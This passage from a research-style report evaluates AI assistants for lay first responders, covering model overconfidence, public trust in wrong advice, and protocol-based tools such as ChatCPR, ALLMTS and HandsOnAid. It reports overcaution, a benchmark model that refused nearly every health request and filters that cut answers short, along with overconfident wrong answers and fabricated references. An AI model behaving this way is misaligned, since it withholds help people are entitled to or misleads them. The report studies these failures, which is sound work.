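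GPT-5 was much better calibrated than the older models. GPT-4o stated high confidence in about five in six of its wrong answers, compared with about one in five for GPT-5. But when the correct option was removed, GPT-5 chose a wrong one in about 81% of cases, more often than GPT-4o did. GPT-5's stated confidence fell to 69.1%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 86.3%. A user who saw only the chosen answer would not have known that GPT-5 had become less confident.

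This result is weaker evidence about missing facts than it appears, because the experiment removed only the correct option and left the case descriptions intact. A model that had worked out the right diagnosis might reasonably not choose "insufficient information", because the case description contained enough information. "None of these" would have been a fairer option. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when a responder forgets to mention that someone has diabetes.

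Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the questions, for example that some clinical details might be incomplete. The models' confidence hardly changed, which the researchers describe as a failure to take in uncertainty. But accuracy hardly changed either. The warnings removed no facts, so a model was arguably right to keep its confidence steady.

Script concordance tests are closer to an emergency because they test how far a new fact should change a judgment. The test-taker reads a case with a possible diagnosis, learns one more fact, and says how much more or less likely the diagnosis now is. Examiners score the answer against the opinions of an expert panel. Suppose a man has chest pain that could be a heart attack, and his wife adds that he moved a sofa yesterday. The new fact should make a heart attack seem a little less likely, but not nearly enough to justify cancelling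 the ambulance.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* reports results on 750 such questions. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.8%), o1-preview (58.5%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (54.4%). The models matched or beat medical students on several exams but scored below senior residents and fully qualified physicians. The low score of o1-preview is surprising because it writes out intermediate reasoning and usually does better than GPT-4o on medical tests.

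AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the models' poor performance to overconfidence. In ICT&Health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, researcher Liam McCoy adds that models give too much weight to trivial details and fail to revise their conclusions when the facts change. Some of the tuning developers use to make models more helpful apparently made the overconfidence worse. Such overconfidence would fit the earlier finding that models doing triage in stages hold on to the first complaint.

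It is unclear whether the newest models are less overconfident. GPT-5's calibration is the best evidence that they might be, but that result comes from exam questions with four options, and GPT-5 is itself several releases old. In a test by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both scored 78%, while the older Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 64%. But that test measured clinical competence rather than confidence, and the models still struggled at the start of a case, when there was little information. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that larger models answered questions about medical images more accurately than smaller ones but were still overconfident.

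A model could also avoid wrong answers by declining to answer. The chatbots in Tiller and colleagues' audit did this only twice in 250 questions, and both refusals came from Meta AI. More refusals would not necessarily help. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, a study of Claude Fable 5's first deployment, describes a benchmark in which one model accepted no medical misinformation because it refused nearly every request. The study proposes that developers also measure how often a safety filter reroutes or cuts short an answer to an ordinary health question. It did not track what users did next. For a first responder, choking instructions that break off halfway could well be worse than an immediate refusal. In an emergency, a useful refusal would tell the responder to call the emergency number.

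### Whether laypeople notice wrong advice

The Oxford participants were poor at picking the right conditions from a model's suggestions. Experiments that ask people to rate medical answers have had somewhat more encouraging results.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024) took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public. They had GPT-3, now long obsolete, answer the same questions, and four physicians sorted its answers into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 laypeople rated a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them.

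| Laypeople's ratings | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants judged 87% of the inaccurate answers valid and were nearly as willing to follow them as they were to follow the accurate ones. In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer and were right about half the time. They were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones, so people as well as models can be poorly calibrated.

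The study's title claims more than these numbers support. An answer counted as inaccurate if three of the four physicians rated it "maybe" and the fourth rated it accurate, so the low-accuracy group includes answers that no physician considered wrong. The doctors' answers were also a weak comparison, since some were hurried and full of typing errors. GPT-3's age matters less, because the experiment tested whether readers notice errors. Newer models make fewer errors but also write more convincingly, and it isn't clear whether readers would be more or less likely to catch the errors that remain.

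People were better at telling accurate from inaccurate advice in a recent survey. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 adults, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot exchanges about five health problems. On average, 75% of participants agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, and 23% agreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate. Participants also rated their trust in the inaccurate advice about two points lower on a seven-point scale. Age and confidence in understanding health information made no significant difference.

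The averages hide large differences between the five pieces of wrong advice.

| Wrong advice about | Wording | Called it inaccurate | Called it accurate | Would follow it (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | Confident | 76.5% | 11.3% | 2.44 |
| A child's high fever | Confident | 71.3% | 17.4% | 2.54 |
| A rash | Confident | 58.3% | 21.7% | 2.87 |
| Chest pain | Tentative | 41.7% | 27.0% | 3.75 |
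| Headache with disturbed vision | Tentative | 41.7% | 35.7% | 3.71 |

In Denecke and Gabarron's study, fewer than half of the participants rejected the wrong advice about chest pain, while about three quarters rejected the wrong advice about heartburn. These figures do not support their suggestion that false reassurance is easier to spot for conditions that people know to be dangerous, such as chest pain.

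The wording may explain the difference better. The heartburn answer was to ignore the problem because heartburn "is never dangerous", a claim many people would doubt. The headache answer was that it was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", with advice to rest and drink water. If that pattern is real, a hedged error is more persuasive than a blunt one, and using "probably" more often in a chatbot's answers could make its false reassurances harder to reject. Five answers about five different problems cannot establish this. Denecke and Gabarron also judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's check, and did not vary the order of the scenarios.

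Participants thought the tentative answers sounded about as confident as the answers written to sound confident, rating them 5.0 and 4.9 out of 7 respectively, averaged across scenarios. They gave the lowest ratings to wrong answers of both kinds, so they may have been rating how much they agreed with the advice.

Users' impressions of their own judgment are not much help either. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, surveyed 546 Chinese adults who had asked a chatbot about symptoms. Those who rated its explanations highly were more likely to report that it helped them judge how serious their symptoms were. Ding and Wang did not compare those judgments with diagnoses, and someone the chatbot had falsely reassured could have given the same answer.

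### Physicians change right answers too

Physicians are a useful comparison for lay responders because they can judge an answer on its content. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer and could change their own. CORA is an assistant that retrieves and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports.

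The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. However, the study had no group that reconsidered each question without help, so reconsidering alone could explain part of the gain.

The average does not show how the physicians responded to bad advice. They started with the right answer in 48 of the cases where CORA was wrong, and abandoned it in 17 of those 48. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. They did not follow the assistant blindly, but they did not reliably tell its good advice from its bad either.

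*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial that is closer to a live encounter. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In a random subset, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The physicians' lists of up to three diagnoses contained the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The gain for their first-choice diagnosis was smaller, from 47.8% to 57.0%, and could be due to chance.

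To measure over-reliance, the trial also had the assistant produce suggestions in consultations where the physicians couldn't see them. This showed how often a physician and the software made the same mistake independently. When the main suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and in 38.8% if they couldn't. Only the difference of 17 points could reflect reliance, and it was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). A trial this small could easily miss a real effect, so the result doesn't settle whether the physicians relied too much on the assistant.

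Both the benefit and the risk may differ in practice. Cusacovich and colleagues chose difficult cases and barred the physicians from looking anything up, which favours the assistant. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Checks that a novice lacks

Neither study included lay first responders, so applying the findings to them is an inference. The main reason to expect novices to do worse is that physicians have several ways to catch an error. The dermatologists committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, so they could see any disagreement, whereas a lay responder may have no answer to compare with the model's. A physician can also examine the patient for a sign that would contradict the advice, notice that a dose is a hundred times too high, or recognise that a cited guideline concerns a different condition.

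A novice can also rely on a model too little. Suppose a responder working alone would choose the right course of action in 45 of 100 situations and the model in 80, with independent errors. If he always followed the model, he would be right 80 times. If he accepted good advice and resisted bad advice at the rates the dermatologists did, he would be right only about 70 times, because he would reject a lot of good advice. When a model is much better than its user, general scepticism causes more errors than it prevents. The calculation assumes that the model has an accurate description of the scene, but the Oxford study suggests that it often does not.

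A model's advice not to call for help deserves much more suspicion than its advice to call. Suppose the responder alone would miss 30% of emergencies and the model 10%. If he calls whenever he thinks the case is an emergency or the model's answer says it is, and their errors are independent, he misses 3%. He also raises more false alarms. If he and the model would each raise one in 20% of harmless cases, the combined rate is 36%. In practice he would miss more than 3% of emergencies, because the model depends on what he noticed and typed, so some of their misses would overlap. But the rule requires no medical knowledge, and a responder who follows it will still call when he is worried, even if the model's answer is falsely reassuring.

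### Disclaimers, citations and displayed confidence

Adding a disclaimer is the easiest remedy, but little evidence suggests that it works. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50.4% to 88.7% for answers with a disclaimer. Several answers without one scored just as high, including the wrong advice about a rash, at about 88%. The content of the advice seems to have mattered more than the presence of a disclaimer. The disclaimers varied in wording and the researchers did not assign them at random, so a modest effect remains possible.

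Disclaimers probably also help little, because a sentence that appears under every answer cannot help anyone find the wrong ones. A model that always states 76% confidence has the same defect. A warning tied to the symptom could do more. One of the survey's chatbot answers said that the chest pain could be a heart attack and told the user to call the emergency services immediately. The useful warning was in that advice, and the disclaimer at the end added little.

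Telling people a machine wrote the answer doesn't seem to help much either. In another experiment by Shekar and colleagues, 100 people saw answers randomly labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. They trusted accurate AI answers more when the label named a doctor. The labels didn't detectably change their trust in inaccurate ones, where extra caution would have been most useful.

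Citations are more promising for people who can read them critically. When most of the physicians rating a question judged that at least one of CORA's citations supported its answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when none did. But wrong answers were also more persuasive when a citation seemed to support them. Among physicians who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from CORA, 23 of 25 (92%) kept their own answer if they found no citation supportive, compared with 8 of 23 (34.8%) if they judged that a citation supported CORA.

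Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. A physician already inclined to believe the wrong answer may have read its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The groups were also small. But the physicians were specialists or trainees in the field the questions covered and had time to read the sources. A layperson is unlikely to be better at noticing that a genuine guideline doesn't support the claim attached to it.

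Ordinary chatbots' citations may not be genuine. No chatbot in Tiller and colleagues' audit produced a fully accurate list of references. *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research* found that only 128 of 360 requested references (35.6%) were real articles with correct details. Some of the others combined real authors with nonexistent titles. Even if a citation is real, a responder with both hands on a wound cannot open the link. Citations could still help someone prepare for an emergency, or help a developer or instructor check an assistant in advance.

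Displaying the model's confidence is the remedy with the least evidence. Denecke and Gabarron propose confidence meters and visual risk indicators but did not test them. A meter would also need accurate confidence estimates, which prompting alone does not reliably produce. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* found that no way of asking for confidence consistently improved on the basic method.

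Even a perfectly calibrated number could mislead a responder. Suppose a chatbot correctly reports a 90% chance that a man's chest pain is a pulled muscle, with a heart attack accounting for most of the remaining 10%. Many people would take the 90% as a reason to wait, although the chance of a heart attack is well above the 2% threshold worked out earlier. A more helpful display would show the chance of an emergency next to an instruction to call emergency services.

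## Assistants built on first-aid and triage protocols

Developers can make bad answers less likely by basing the model's answers on guidance that clinicians have approved, whereas disclaimers, citations and confidence meters leave the responder to spot bad answers. Several assistants built on approved guidance score much higher than ordinary chatbots on their developers' tests, but those tests mostly begin after someone has recognised the emergency and described it well.

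### Three ways to tie a model to a protocol

The simplest method is to write the protocol into the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. For CPR, the instructions might tell the model to ask whether the person is awake and breathing normally, make sure someone has called an ambulance, and then explain where to press, how hard and how fast. The model still composes every sentence, so it can skip a step or add one. This method probably works best for a single emergency with a short protocol.

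Retrieval suits a larger body of guidance. Software stores the guidelines in a searchable library, finds the passages that most closely match the user's message, and gives them to the model along with the message. When a guideline changes, the developer only has to replace the text. But the search may return the wrong passage, and even when it returns the right one, the model may misinterpret it.

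In a stricter design, the model reads the description of the patient and answers a protocol's yes-or-no questions, and ordinary software uses a fixed rule to turn those answers into a disposition. The model cannot make up a disposition that the protocol doesn't contain, but it can still answer a question wrongly.

### ChatCPR

ChatCPR, which Desai, Majhail and colleagues describe in *An Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Instructor* (2026), coaches a bystander through CPR. The team based it on American emergency dispatchers' training materials and released it in May 2026 for anyone to use or adapt. The release includes the prompts and guidelines behind it, so ChatCPR seems to rely mainly on written instructions.

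UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* reports that researchers first tested six families of general models on simulated emergencies. The scenarios varied the patient's age, from toddler to elderly, and the cause, such as drowning or collapsing while jogging. The researchers checked the instructions for basic steps, such as where to press and how fast, and for more advanced ones that make compressions more effective, such as letting the chest rise fully each time. They then compared ChatCPR, the AI coach, with human dispatchers on recordings of 12 real emergency calls.

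| | Basic steps | Advanced steps |
|---|---|---|
| General models, simulations (average) | 90% | 70% |
| Lowest and highest general model | 79% (Gemini), 97% (Grok and Claude) | 61% (Llama), 75% (ChatGPT) |
| ChatCPR, same simulations | 100% | 100% |
| Dispatchers, 12 recorded calls | 85% | 63% |
| ChatCPR, same calls | 100% | 99% |

ChatCPR's perfect score in the simulations is the least informative result here because the team designed ChatCPR around the general models' mistakes, revised it repeatedly to remove particular faults, and then scored it on the same scenarios. The score shows that developers can fix the faults they know about, but it provides little evidence about faults that those scenarios didn't bring out.

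The recorded calls are a better test because they came from a separate set, but no caller heard ChatCPR. The study compared what each dispatcher said with what ChatCPR would have said. The callers were responding to the dispatcher, and might have misunderstood an instruction from ChatCPR, argued, or hung up. Nobody gave chest compressions on ChatCPR's instructions either, so the study could not measure how deep or fast the compressions would be, or how soon they would begin.

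Checklist scoring also favors complete instructions, which are not always what a caller needs. A dispatcher who skips the advice about letting the chest rise, because the caller is crying and has only just started pressing, loses a point but may have made the right choice. The general models averaged higher than the dispatchers on both kinds of step, although on different cases. This is probably because text written in quiet conditions does well on this kind of checklist, not because ordinary chatbots are already better than dispatchers at getting a frightened person to do CPR.

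The 12 calls also exclude one of the main ways telephone CPR fails, which is that nobody recognises the cardiac arrest during the call. Researchers chose calls in which the dispatcher had given CPR instructions, so someone had already recognised the arrest. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that up to 25% of arrests go unrecognised in the first call. Even perfect compression instructions don't help those patients unless the assistant recognises the arrest when the dispatcher did not.

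In the interview *ChatCPR* (Desai, Ayers and Horvat, 2026), team members describe someone asking a phone's voice assistant, "Help me do CPR." A person who asks for that has already worked out what is wrong. An earlier general chatbot had difficulty getting to that point. Gendler and colleagues report that in the 2023 test, Bing failed to ask for the address in five of the ten dialogues in which the bystander was unsure about the patient's breathing.

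Desai, Ayers and Horvat acknowledge most of these gaps. They call for trials with real callers to test whether ChatCPR gets compressions started sooner and improves survival, and for research on how it performs amid panic, crying and background noise. They also consider a voice interface essential, since the responder's hands should be on the patient's chest. It is also unclear whether the legal protection for bystanders who give CPR still applies when software is coaching them.

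Given those gaps, the claim in the same interview that this is AI that "could help save lives right now, today" goes too far. The Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* also goes too far by putting ChatCPR on a timeline of CPR breakthroughs that includes closed-chest compressions and the first defibrillator for public use. Investigators at the Safar Center, a resuscitation research centre in Pittsburgh, co-wrote the study. The Danish volunteer trial raised the rate of bystander CPR by 11 percentage points without improving survival, and ChatCPR has not yet been shown to affect even what bystanders do.

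The study shows that careful instructions can make a language model cover nearly every step of a short protocol, even if it isn't the most capable model. The team deliberately used a relatively small one, according to MedCity News' *ChatGPT Wants to Improve Your Health*, and Ayers hopes ChatCPR can eventually run on a phone without a connection.

### Retrieval in emergency care

In hospital triage, retrieval has mainly reduced false alarms. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tested retrieval on 236 real cases from a Hong Kong emergency department. The system summarises the triage nurse's note, picks up to two relevant sections of the local triage guideline, and finds similar patients among 3,000 other cases from the same department. The model then makes three provisional recommendations, one each from the general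 definitions of the triage levels, the guideline sections and the similar cases, and reconciles them into one of five levels. Senior nurses determined the correct level for each case without seeing the original rating.

With retrieval, the model (DeepSeek-V3) chose the right level in 80.2% of cases, compared with 54.2% without it. When Wong and Wong grouped the five levels into immediate, urgent and non-urgent, the share of patients rated too high fell from 28.8% to 12.7%. The share rated too low barely changed, at 1.3% with retrieval and 1.7% without. (These are shares of all patients, not of emergencies.)

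Although that change was small, the under-triaged patients were different. Without retrieval, the model recognised all 46 immediate patients but under-triaged four urgent patients as non-urgent. With retrieval, it rated no urgent patients as non-urgent but rated three of the 46 immediate patients as urgent. At that hospital, urgent patients typically wait about 32 minutes and non-urgent ones about four hours, so it isn't obvious which set of errors is worse. With so few errors, the difference could also be due to chance. But the model without retrieval caught every immediate patient partly because it was more cautious, rating 86 people as immediate compared with 56 when it used retrieval. Retrieved guidance that makes a model more precise can also make it less cautious, and caution is usually more important for a lay responder.

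The patients' later outcomes are consistent with this. Of 130 patients who turned out to need substantial treatment or a hospital bed, the retrieval system had rated 124 as urgent or immediate, the model without retrieval 122 and the nurses on duty 117. Retrieval therefore helped little in finding seriously ill patients and more in recognising those who could wait.

A bystander couldn't supply the kind of notes this system works from. Nurses wrote them and included vital signs such as blood pressure, and the case library consists of similar notes. The search would have much less to match if someone typed "he's gone grey and sweaty".

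Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering*, tested retrieval on a subject closer to first aid. They collected about 24,300 multiple-choice questions from practice tests for American ambulance staff, a library of teaching material and four million patient records. The small model Qwen3-4B answered 72.4% of the public test questions correctly when it reasoned step by step without retrieval. Searching the teaching material raised this to 76.5%, and adding the patient records raised it to 78.1%. The score reached about 81% when the software also identified each question's subject and certification level, searched only matching material and told the model to take both into account in its reasoning.

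OpenAI's o3, a much larger model that is now well out of date, scored 92.4% without retrieval. Retrieval made up only part of the difference between a small model and a large one, a limitation that matters most for assistants that have to fit on a phone. Ge and colleagues' library included video transcripts and flashcards as well as official guidelines, so the retrieved text may not have been approved.

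Every model Ge and colleagues tested scored lowest on questions for emergency medical responders, the most basic of the four certification levels, and highest on questions for paramedics. The basic level is the closest to what a lay first responder does. Ge and colleagues suggest that the basic questions are more procedural, while the paramedic questions resemble the medical text that models are trained on. If so, a model's success on advanced medical exams is a particularly poor predictor of the quality of its first-aid guidance.

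### ALLMTS, where a fixed rule decides

ALLMTS (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) is a telephone triage system in which the language model never chooses the disposition. It is built on a commercial set of 314 guidelines that telephone nurses use for adult callers, and it starts from the short note that a nurse writes during a call. In one test case, a 59-year-old woman dropped a pan when her left arm suddenly went weak half an hour before the call. Her arm recovered completely within five minutes, but such an episode can be a warning of a stroke, so the correct disposition is to go to the emergency department now.

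1. Extract the basics. The model picks out the patient's age and sex, if the note states them, and the main reason for the call, in this case sudden arm weakness.
2. Make a shortlist. Software removes guidelines that don't fit the patient and keeps the 50 whose titles best match the note.
3. Choose a guideline. The model picks one title from the shortlist. If two fit, a life-threatening condition takes priority.
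4. Answer the questions. The guideline has a list of yes-or-no questions for each disposition, from calling an ambulance down to care at home. The model answers all of them, and anything the note doesn't mention counts as "no".
5. Apply the rule. Ordinary software reads the answers from the most urgent level downwards and stops at the first "yes". The disposition attached to that question is the result.
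6. Switch guidelines if necessary. Some questions carry a link to a more suitable guideline. If the first "yes" has such a link, the software repeats the questioning with the linked guideline, up to five times.

The actual guidelines are proprietary, but suppose the question at the ambulance level was whether the weakness was still present, and the question at the next level was whether it had come and gone. The answers would be "no" and "yes", so the software would recommend the emergency department. A nurse who disagreed could see which question had led to that recommendation.

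Janiszewski and colleagues compared this system with three other ways of using the same model, GPT-5.2, on 566 written cases with 14 possible dispositions.

| Method | Right disposition | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Model with the selected guideline pasted in | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% |

Most of the gain came from giving the model the right guideline. The fixed rule added five percentage points and produced a record of how each decision was made. Web search made little difference. This is consistent with the Oxford study, where the one model that searched the internet did no better than the others at getting people to the right level of care.

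The gap between 47% and 95% exaggerates how much better ALLMTS is at recognising urgency. Some of the 14 dispositions differ only slightly, such as seeing a doctor within 24 hours and telephoning one within that time. A model without the guidelines has to guess which of these they recommend. When Janiszewski and colleagues had the model without guidelines choose among five broad levels of urgency instead, it was right in 67% of cases and underestimated the urgency in 8%.

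The cases also favoured ALLMTS by design. Each was written to test one question in one of the guidelines that ALLMTS runs on, so it contained the fact needed to answer that question. LaGrange Medical Software, which owns the guidelines, wrote the cases by having a language model draft them and nurse editors revise them. Janiszewski and colleagues work for Vstorm, LaGrange's software development partner, under a nondisclosure agreement. They disclose the partnership and acknowledge that the test is circular. The 95% result therefore measures how faithfully the software carries out these guidelines rather than how well it would triage callers.

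The comparison with nurses is similarly limited. On 50 of the cases, which the company has released publicly, ALLMTS made one error (98% accuracy), while five expert triage nurses averaged 94.4%. The nurses' figure comes from validating the cases rather than from a trial against the software. Janiszewski and colleagues describe the two as on a par, and the results don't support a stronger claim.

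ALLMTS did far worse on cases written by other people. It was right in only 41% of 43 vignettes from one earlier study and 58% of 37 from another. It rated the urgency too low in 34% and 29% of them, respectively, although these figures include cases in which no question got a "yes" and the system gave no disposition. That happened often in the first set. In the second, most errors were wrong answers that looked like any other result. Clinical experts judged that many of these vignettes lacked the detail needed to reach a disposition without a further question.

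A bystander's description is likely to have the same problem. ALLMTS treats anything the description leaves out as a "no", and because its rule stops at the most urgent "yes", a forgotten detail usually makes the result less urgent. Someone who reports vomiting but forgets to mention a skipped insulin injection gets the disposition for vomiting. The main exceptions are questions with a built-in exclusion, such as one that ignores a few streaks of blood in vomit on a single occasion, where leaving out the detail can make the result more urgent. Treating omissions as "no" is the wrong default where missing an emergency is worse than overestimating urgency. For lay responders, the more important version is one that Janiszewski and colleagues are developing, which can mark an answer as unknown and then ask the caller or hand the case to a nurse.

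### HandsOnAid, an assistant that works offline

ChatCPR and ALLMTS both assume a capable model, which in practice usually requires a connection to a server. *HandsOnAid*, from November 2026, tests what a small model can do on a phone alone, for instance after an earthquake or on a boat. Its developers, at the Islamic University of Technology in Dhaka, took Google's 2024 model Gemma 2B and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further, on FirstAidQA, a collection of 5,550 short first-aid questions and answers. Fine-tuning constrains the model less than the methods described above, because the examples influence what it tends to write but no approved text is supplied when it answers.

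The developers compared seven versions on 41 new questions, 11 of them about life-threatening emergencies. Four large language models scored each answer from 0 to 5 against a reference based on Australian and New Zealand guidelines. A 5 meant complete instructions that a layperson could follow alone, and an answer containing any of twelve listed dangers could score no higher than 1. Six of the seven versions were heavily compressed to save memory, with each of the model's numbers stored in 4 bits.

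| Version | Mean score, all questions | Mean score, life-threatening questions | Answers flagged as dangerous by at least one judge (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.26 | 1.11 | 16 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.34 | 1.98 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned, lighter compression (8-bit) | 2.32 | 1.93 | 11 |
| Fine-tuned, second attempt if the answer is too short | 2.36 | 2.11 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned, with safety check | 2.32 | 2.11 | 9 |
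| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 2.51 | 2.16 | 8 |
| Original model, with retrieval | 1.39 | 1.14 | 19 |

Fine-tuning helped a good deal, raising the mean score by more than a point and cutting the average answer from 134 words to 43, which helps someone reading in an emergency. None of the additions made a statistically significant difference. A medical professional who scored 40 of the answers without knowing which version produced them gave similar marks.

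Scores varied widely around the average of 2.51. For the best version, 58% of the judges' scores were a 3 or 4, meaning a mostly usable answer with something missing, and 13% were a 0 or 1. Some of the lowest scores depend on the choice of guideline, since the scoring treats abdominal thrusts for choking as dangerous. But every version did worse on the life-threatening questions than on the full set.

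The safety check shows why having the same small model review its own answers gives little protection. After writing an answer, the model compared it with a list of dangers and labelled it safe or unsafe. Software replaced any unsafe answer with a fixed message to keep the person still, watch their breathing, and give no food, drink or medicine. The number of answers that at least one judge flagged stayed at nine, although the number that all four flagged fell from four to two. The model's list of dangers was shorter than the judges' and omitted persisting with direct pressure when it has clearly failed, so the check did not cover the missing tourniquet discussed earlier. If the check had caught that error, the fixed message would have told the responder to keep a badly bleeding patient still and would not have mentioned the bleeding.

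The tourniquet question was one of the two on which the assistant did worst. When told that ten minutes of firm pressure had not slowed the bleeding from a forearm, the fine-tuned model recommended another 10 to 20 minutes of pressure. It also recommended CPR if the person became unconscious or showed signs of shock, although someone in shock may well be awake and breathing. For a conscious adult choking, it recommended starting CPR immediately, without trying back blows first.

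The training data may explain much of this. The developers found that only five of the 4,441 answers they had used for training mentioned a tourniquet, and none said to place it 5 to 7 cm above the wound.

| Detail in the reference answers | Training answers that contain it |
|---|---|
| Five rescue breaths before compressions after drowning | 0 |
| 30 compressions to 2 breaths | 3 |
| Naloxone for an opioid overdose | 2 |
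| Rolling an injured person without bending the spine | 1 |
| Back blows for choking | 11 |

A keyword search misses advice worded differently, so the true counts may be somewhat higher. The developers also note that they tested only one model and one collection, so they cannot show that the data alone limited performance. A newer small model might score better with the same data, but fine-tuning on 4,441 answers is a poor way to teach a step that almost none of them contains.

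Retrieval could have filled these gaps if it had searched a different source, but it searched the same training answers, partly because the developers worried that unfamiliar text might confuse the model. They also switched it off for seven topics on which they knew the collection was thin or misleading, including tourniquets, infant choking, opioid overdoses and drowning. The retrieval version therefore had no extra help on several of the most dangerous emergencies. A test that searched the actual guidelines would show more about what retrieval can do for a small model.

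### What a delay costs

On a Google Pixel 7 Pro in airplane mode, the fine-tuned model took an average of 6.9 seconds to show its first text and 14.9 seconds to finish an answer. At the recommended CPR rate of 100 to 120 compressions a minute, a rescuer would do 11 to 14 compressions before the first text appeared and 25 to 30 before the answer was finished.

However, the full answer time overstates the wait. Once text began to appear, it came at about six words a second, more than twice the speed of ordinary speech. If the phone read the answer aloud, the responder would wait about seven seconds and then listen for another 20 or so. The content of the first sentence therefore matters more than the full answer time. An answer that opens with "start pressing on the chest" delays compressions much less than one that begins with a paragraph about staying calm.

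Seven seconds is also short compared with the median of 151 seconds that Scottish callers took to start compressions after the dispatcher recognised the arrest. Wrong instructions are a much bigger problem for HandsOnAid than slow ones. But the timings come from ten questions on a single phone. A full answer took 17.5 seconds with four processor threads instead of six, and could take even longer on cheaper phones, which may be what people have where ambulances are scarce.

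Systems that do more work before answering can be much slower. Wong and Wong's retrieval system, run on a desktop computer with a model on a remote server, took about a minute per case. That is acceptable in a hospital triage room, but a responder who waited for it would miss 100 to 120 chest compressions. In Ge and colleagues' simulated certification exams, a version of Qwen3-32B with retrieval and guided reasoning took 75 minutes to complete the test for emergency medical responders with 92% accuracy, while the plain model took 22 minutes with 83% accuracy. The exam adapts to the test taker, so the two did not answer identical questions. The higher accuracy may be worth the extra time when the question is how to dress a burn, but probably not when someone has no pulse.

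An app could avoid part of the delay by showing or speaking the opening questions and the instruction to call for help from stored text while the model is still working, since these don't depend on the case. A phone could also store expert-checked pages, as the Red Cross apps do, and use the small model only to match the responder's words to a page, which the app would show unchanged. The model could still pick the wrong page, but it could not omit the tourniquet from the right one. This seems a more promising use of a weak model than having it write the instructions, though none of the studies here tested such a design with lay responders.

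### What each design leaves open

| Design | Errors it makes less likely | Errors it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions (ChatCPR) | Forgotten steps in a short, known protocol | An emergency that the protocol doesn't cover, or that nobody has recognised |
| Retrieval | Outdated or half-remembered guidance, if the library is good | A gap in the library, the wrong passage, or a misreading of the right one |
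| Questions with a fixed rule (ALLMTS) | Invented dispositions and decisions that nobody can trace | The wrong guideline, a wrong answer to a question, or a missing fact |
| Fine-tuning (HandsOnAid) | Long, vague answers | Any step that the training examples leave out |

None of these designs can correct a false observation by itself. In the earlier example, a man finds his wife gasping on the kitchen floor and types that she is breathing but won't wake up. A search for those words would probably return the guidance on the recovery position, which is correct for an unconscious person who is breathing normally. The woman would get no compressions even if the model repeated that guidance accurately, and citing a respected guideline might make the mistake harder to question.

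A fixed rule would do better in one respect, because unresponsiveness is a red flag on any scale and a system like ALLMTS would probably still send an ambulance. But ALLMTS returns only a disposition, with no instructions for the minutes before the ambulance arrives. Written instructions could prevent the error if they required the model to ask whether the person was breathing normally, not just whether they were breathing.

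The choice of protocol can fail in a similar way. A cardiac arrest sometimes begins with brief jerking movements that look like a seizure. If the responder reports a fit and the assistant loads its seizure guidance, it may follow that guideline correctly at every step while the patient goes without CPR. ALLMTS prioritises life-threatening conditions and links guidelines to one another, which can guard against this error, but both defences depend on the note containing some sign of a heart problem. Janiszewski and colleagues' record of each answered question would help a reviewer find the mistake, but only after the emergency.

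An assistant could reduce this risk by asking the dispatcher's two opening questions, about consciousness and breathing, before it chooses a protocol. This would add several seconds to every conversation, including the many about minor injuries such as sprained ankles. The short delay is worthwhile if the assistant will follow its chosen protocol exactly.

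## Supervision by dispatchers, clinicians and instructors

A person who can question the responder may catch a false observation that software would act on. Whether this helps depends largely on timing, because a cardiac arrest allows a minute or two for questioning, while a slowly worsening illness may allow hours.

| Who checks, and when | Errors they can catch | Cardiac arrest | Heavy bleeding | Slowly worsening illness |
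|---|---|---|---|---|
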